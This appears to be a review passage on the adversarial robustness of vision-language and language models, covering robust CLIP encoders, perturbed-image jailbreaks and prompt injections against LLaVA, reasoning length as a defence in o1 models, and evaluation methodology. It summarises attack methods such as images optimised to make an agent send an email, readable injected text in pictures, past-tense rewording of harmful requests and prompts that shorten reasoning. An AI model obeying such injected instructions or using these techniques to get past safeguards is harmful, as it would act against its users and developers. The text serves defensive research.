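Many language models that accept pictures use CLIP to convert a picture into embeddings. If a small perturbation can't change the embeddings much, the language model receives nearly the same input as before, whatever the user has asked. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained an encoder for this purpose. For each training picture x, they minimised

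$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

where φ_Org is the original encoder, φ the new one and z the perturbed picture. This is the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues with a distance between embeddings in place of the classifier's loss, so it needs no labels. If the original encoder turns a picture into (0.8, 0.6) and the worst perturbation makes the new one output (0.5, 0.2), the loss is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25. The new encoder also stays close to the old one on unaltered pictures, so a developer can put it into a finished model without retraining the rest. The training took about 0.2% of the computation that the original CLIP had needed.

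Schlarmann and colleagues called their method FARE and compared it with TeCoA, an earlier method that uses ImageNet labels. They put each encoder into LLaVA, an open model, and perturbed 25 pictures to make the model output each of six exact sentences. They ran APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, for 10,000 steps. The attack succeeded much less often with 500 steps, so a shorter run would have made the original encoder look safer than it was. All the attacks in the table could change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

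| Encoder, with the bound used in training | ImageNet accuracy, unaltered | ImageNet accuracy under attack | Targeted attacks on LLaVA that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 150 of 150 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 3 of 150 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 5 of 150 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 0 of 150 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 0 of 150 |

Image robustness carries over to prompt injection in this case. One of the six sentences was a command to send an email through a tool, so the perturbed picture would have worked as a prompt injection in an agent that executes such commands. The attack with this sentence succeeded on all 25 pictures with the original encoder and on none with the robust encoders.

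However, the ImageNet figures poorly predict how much protection an encoder gives. The weakest robust encoder classified only 16.6% of attacked images correctly, yet it stopped 147 of the 150 targeted attacks, because making a model produce an exact sentence is much harder than causing any error. Attacks that aim only for wrong answers are still effective. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, they reduced LLaVA's accuracy on general questions about pictures from 68.3% to 30.5%.

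Another experiment combined 40 harmful requests with a picture optimised to make LLaVA comply. The table shows how many requests produced harmful output.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Original CLIP | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

The robust encoder removed most of the altered picture's effect, even at eight times the bound used in training. It did not stop the dozen or so requests that worked with an unaltered picture, since those succeeded through their text. Schlarmann and colleagues limit their claim to visual input and warn that testing with their attack may overestimate the encoder's resistance to jailbreaks.

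### Words that appear in the picture

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained a CLIP model on perturbed pictures from the start instead of adjusting a finished one, then used perturbed pictures again when training LLaVA to follow instructions. Their encoder labelled 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE in the same tests. It was also larger and trained on far more data, so the training method may not account for the whole gain.

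When they attacked the resulting model with ordinary norm-bounded perturbations, noise no longer worked well, so the optimiser produced readable words in the pictures instead. A robust encoder is meant to pass on what a person can see, including written instructions. More robustness of this kind therefore can't be expected to stop a model from following instructions on a poster or in the text that Trail of Bits hid in large pictures, which becomes legible before it reaches the encoder.

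A robust encoder might still help a model follow its developer's warning about such text. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested this on three versions of LLaVA. They wrote a rude refusal across a photograph of baseball players and added a perturbation of up to 16/255 to make the model repeat the refusal. In some runs, they prompted the model to describe only the parts of the picture that were not text. The table shows the attacker's loss, which is high when the model assigns the refusal a low probability.

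| Encoder in LLaVA | Loss after 300 steps, no warning | Loss after 300 steps, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE, 2/255 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Trained on perturbed pictures throughout, 8/255 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning helped only the most robust version. This is direct but narrow evidence that image robustness can help a model resist an injected instruction. Each figure averages two runs, and the warning made little difference unless the researchers began the model's reply with an innocent description of the photograph. Every attack included a perturbation, so the experiment doesn't show that a robust encoder helps against written words alone.

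McDonald and colleagues also asked models about an object's shape, colour or texture while an attacker altered the image to try to force a wrong answer. The prompt contained a correct description and told the model to trust it over the image. With changes of up to 64/255, repeating the description five times raised the number of steps the attacker needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most robust model, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary one.

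### The effect of longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested several attacks on closely related models. They varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering, and used a variant called o1-v for images. They did no adversarial training for these tasks.

| Attack | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|
| Many false worked examples, in a passage that the model was told to ignore | Success fell towards zero for any fixed number of examples |
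| Instructions on a web page to output a certain word | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Embeddings optimised with the model's weights | Success fell in nearly all tasks, but enough unrestricted embeddings almost always worked |
| Pictures perturbed by up to 16/255 | Success fell from 46% to 39% |
| Harmful requests that a language model rewrote after each failure | Little change |
| Attacks by 40 human testers | Average attempts needed per success rose from 11.0 to 22.6 |

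The figures for pictures come from McDonald and colleagues' account of the study. The perturbations were optimised against other models, so an attacker with o1-v's weights would probably have done better. The web-page result has a similar limit, because the injected instructions were fixed in advance. An attacker that learns from the target's responses, as RL-Hammer does, would probably do better.

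Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result for harmful requests to vague rules. An attacker can often reword a request for dangerous information into a general question that the model is allowed to answer, and thinking longer doesn't settle what the rule should have been. An instruction on a web page is easier to handle because the model only has to recognise that it didn't come from the user.

To explain the results for pictures, McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning can apply a rule to an input the model has understood but can't recover what the encoder has lost. Ordinary LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When the researchers gave such descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to name the subject, more reasoning did not make its answers more accurate.

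They also had the LLaVA models describe each attacked picture before choosing a label. This raised the accuracy of the ordinary version from 38.0% to 44.5%, and that of the most robust version from 62.0% to 73.0%. Only the second gain was statistically significant. With only 200 pictures, though, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 11 points could be due to chance.

The same intervention nearly eliminated one kind of attack and hardly affected another, which is a reason not to infer resistance to injections from resistance to perturbed images, or the reverse. To measure whether the two kinds of resistance are correlated, researchers would have to score many unrelated models on both and compare the rankings. Zaremba and colleagues tested only one family of models, and the injection experiment by McDonald and colleagues used only three versions of LLaVA.

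Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that makes o1-mini reason less, which makes it easier to fool. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where a model reasoned longest, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models benefit from more reasoning, but found that the effect reverses if the intermediate steps are exposed.

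### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many defences for image classifiers, have since argued that research on language models is in a worse position. With two colleagues, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, they write that the new problems are harder in three respects:

- They are harder to define. Anyone can check whether a label is wrong, but people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and no norm bound limits what the attacker may write.
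- They are harder to solve. Text doesn't allow small steps along a gradient, and a developer can't train against a set of attacks that nobody can describe.
- They are harder to evaluate. Researchers often let another language model judge the output, and that judge makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

They point out that even the small-perturbation problem remains largely unsolved, and fear another decade without meaningful progress.

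The argument about definitions applies better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection's goal is often clear, and AgentDojo can check with a program whether the agent sent an email. The other difficulties remain because the attacker can write anything, the workplaces are simulated and commercial agents keep changing.

Rando and colleagues answer four opposing views. Some researchers think the field looks harder only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues agree that real problems matter, but see little hope of solving them if researchers can't solve even carefully limited ones. Others expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than classification errors, because certain outputs are never acceptable. But an attacker can get around a ban on those outputs by splitting a harmful request into harmless questions.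 Such bans help even less against injections, because whether an action like sending an email is acceptable depends on who asked for it.

A third view is that layers of filters can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but object that outsiders can't properly test a complicated, secret system. Finally, many people point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this describes average attacks, while security depends on the worst one.

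That reply is less convincing after the Google DeepMind study, in which the attackers adapted to each model and still found Gemini 4 Argon far harder to break than the Flash models. This is progress against a determined attacker, but Argon still failed in a third of scenarios, so it is not secure.

### Whether people still find the strongest attacks

Rando and colleagues also say that people find worse failures in language models than automated methods do. The evidence they cite is from 2024 and mostly about jailbreaks, and later results support only part of the claim.

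Attacks that optimise text with gradients still do poorly. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, for example, almost always failed against GPT-5 in tests by Hofer and colleagues. Language models used as attackers have done much better. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded more often in Gray Swan scenarios than the human participants had. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences. Its automated attacks broke most of them, and the people in its contest together broke all of them.

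So people are no longer generally better than automated attackers at prompt injection, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI itself reported the GPT-Red result, and few outsiders could afford to train such an attacker. The human contestants also had no comparable chance to practise on the target.

AutoAttack is the same for every network, so a score from 2020 is comparable with one from 2026. When a language model carries out the attack, the score depends on which model is used. In the DeepMind study, Argon looked perfectly secure against the weaker attackers. A published resistance rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the attacking model and the number of queries, and it needs updating whenever a better attacker becomes available.

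### A call for simpler objectives

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) agree with much of this diagnosis but propose a remedy. They want researchers to break the problem into parts that a program can score, use open models whose versions don't change, and set up public leaderboards like those for image classifiers. For example, researchers could test whether an attack makes a model use particular slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general.

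They also propose training a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden phrase. The tester then knows a successful input exists, so an attack that doesn't find one is too weak. Carlini and colleagues used the same reasoning in their 2023 brute-force check of text optimisers.

Such a test would replace a check that image researchers take for granted, that an attack should always succeed when it has no norm bound. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the text, so a failure could mean either that the model is robust or that it was badly tested.

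Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that a simplified test leaves out the filters, monitors and other components real attackers face. Image classifiers that resisted norm-bounded changes still failed against patches and simple changes of colour. A person, rather than an optimiser, discovered that rewording harmful requests in the past tense got past most leading language models. Gilmer and colleagues criticised the norm bound on similar grounds in 2018.

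The objection matters less when a simple objective preserves what makes the attack dangerous. The goals in the DeepMind scenarios are harmless, but each is still an action that the user never requested. Testing a language model by itself could not have revealed EchoLeak, because that attack depended on several other components. Simple objectives are therefore well suited to comparing attack methods, but anyone claiming that a product is secure needs to test the whole product. This fits with Rando and colleagues' request that researchers state whether their papers aim at real-world security or at scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge the papers accordingly.

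### Old scores and old methods

Much of the method behind RobustBench also applies to documents, instructions and pipelines, though its scores don't. AutoAttack counts a model as failing on an image if any of its attacks succeeds. People testing agents can score each scenario the same way, instead of averaging over strong and weak attacks.

The warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018 are also still useful. When Hofer and colleagues attacked agents, random token changes sometimes did better than Greedy Coordinate Gradient. That is one of the warning signs, and it suggests that Greedy Coordinate Gradient was a poor test of those agents.

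The most important practice to keep is testing each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically against it. Fixed attacks made defensive distillation look secure, and ten years later they did the same for the injection filter PIGuard. In both cases, only adaptive attacks exposed the defence's weakness.

Other rules need replacing. RobustBench excludes classifiers that make random choices. The same rule would exclude most language models as people normally use them, so testers have to repeat each attack and report the number of attempts. They also have to replace the norm bound with limits that suit the system, such as where an outsider can write, how many documents the attacker can plant and how many responses the attacker sees. They have to measure the share of ordinary tasks the system completes instead of accuracy on unaltered images.

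When an adaptive attack does badly, as the one by Narisetty and colleagues did against Progent, it still takes further attacks by other people to settle whether the defence is strong or the attack was poor.
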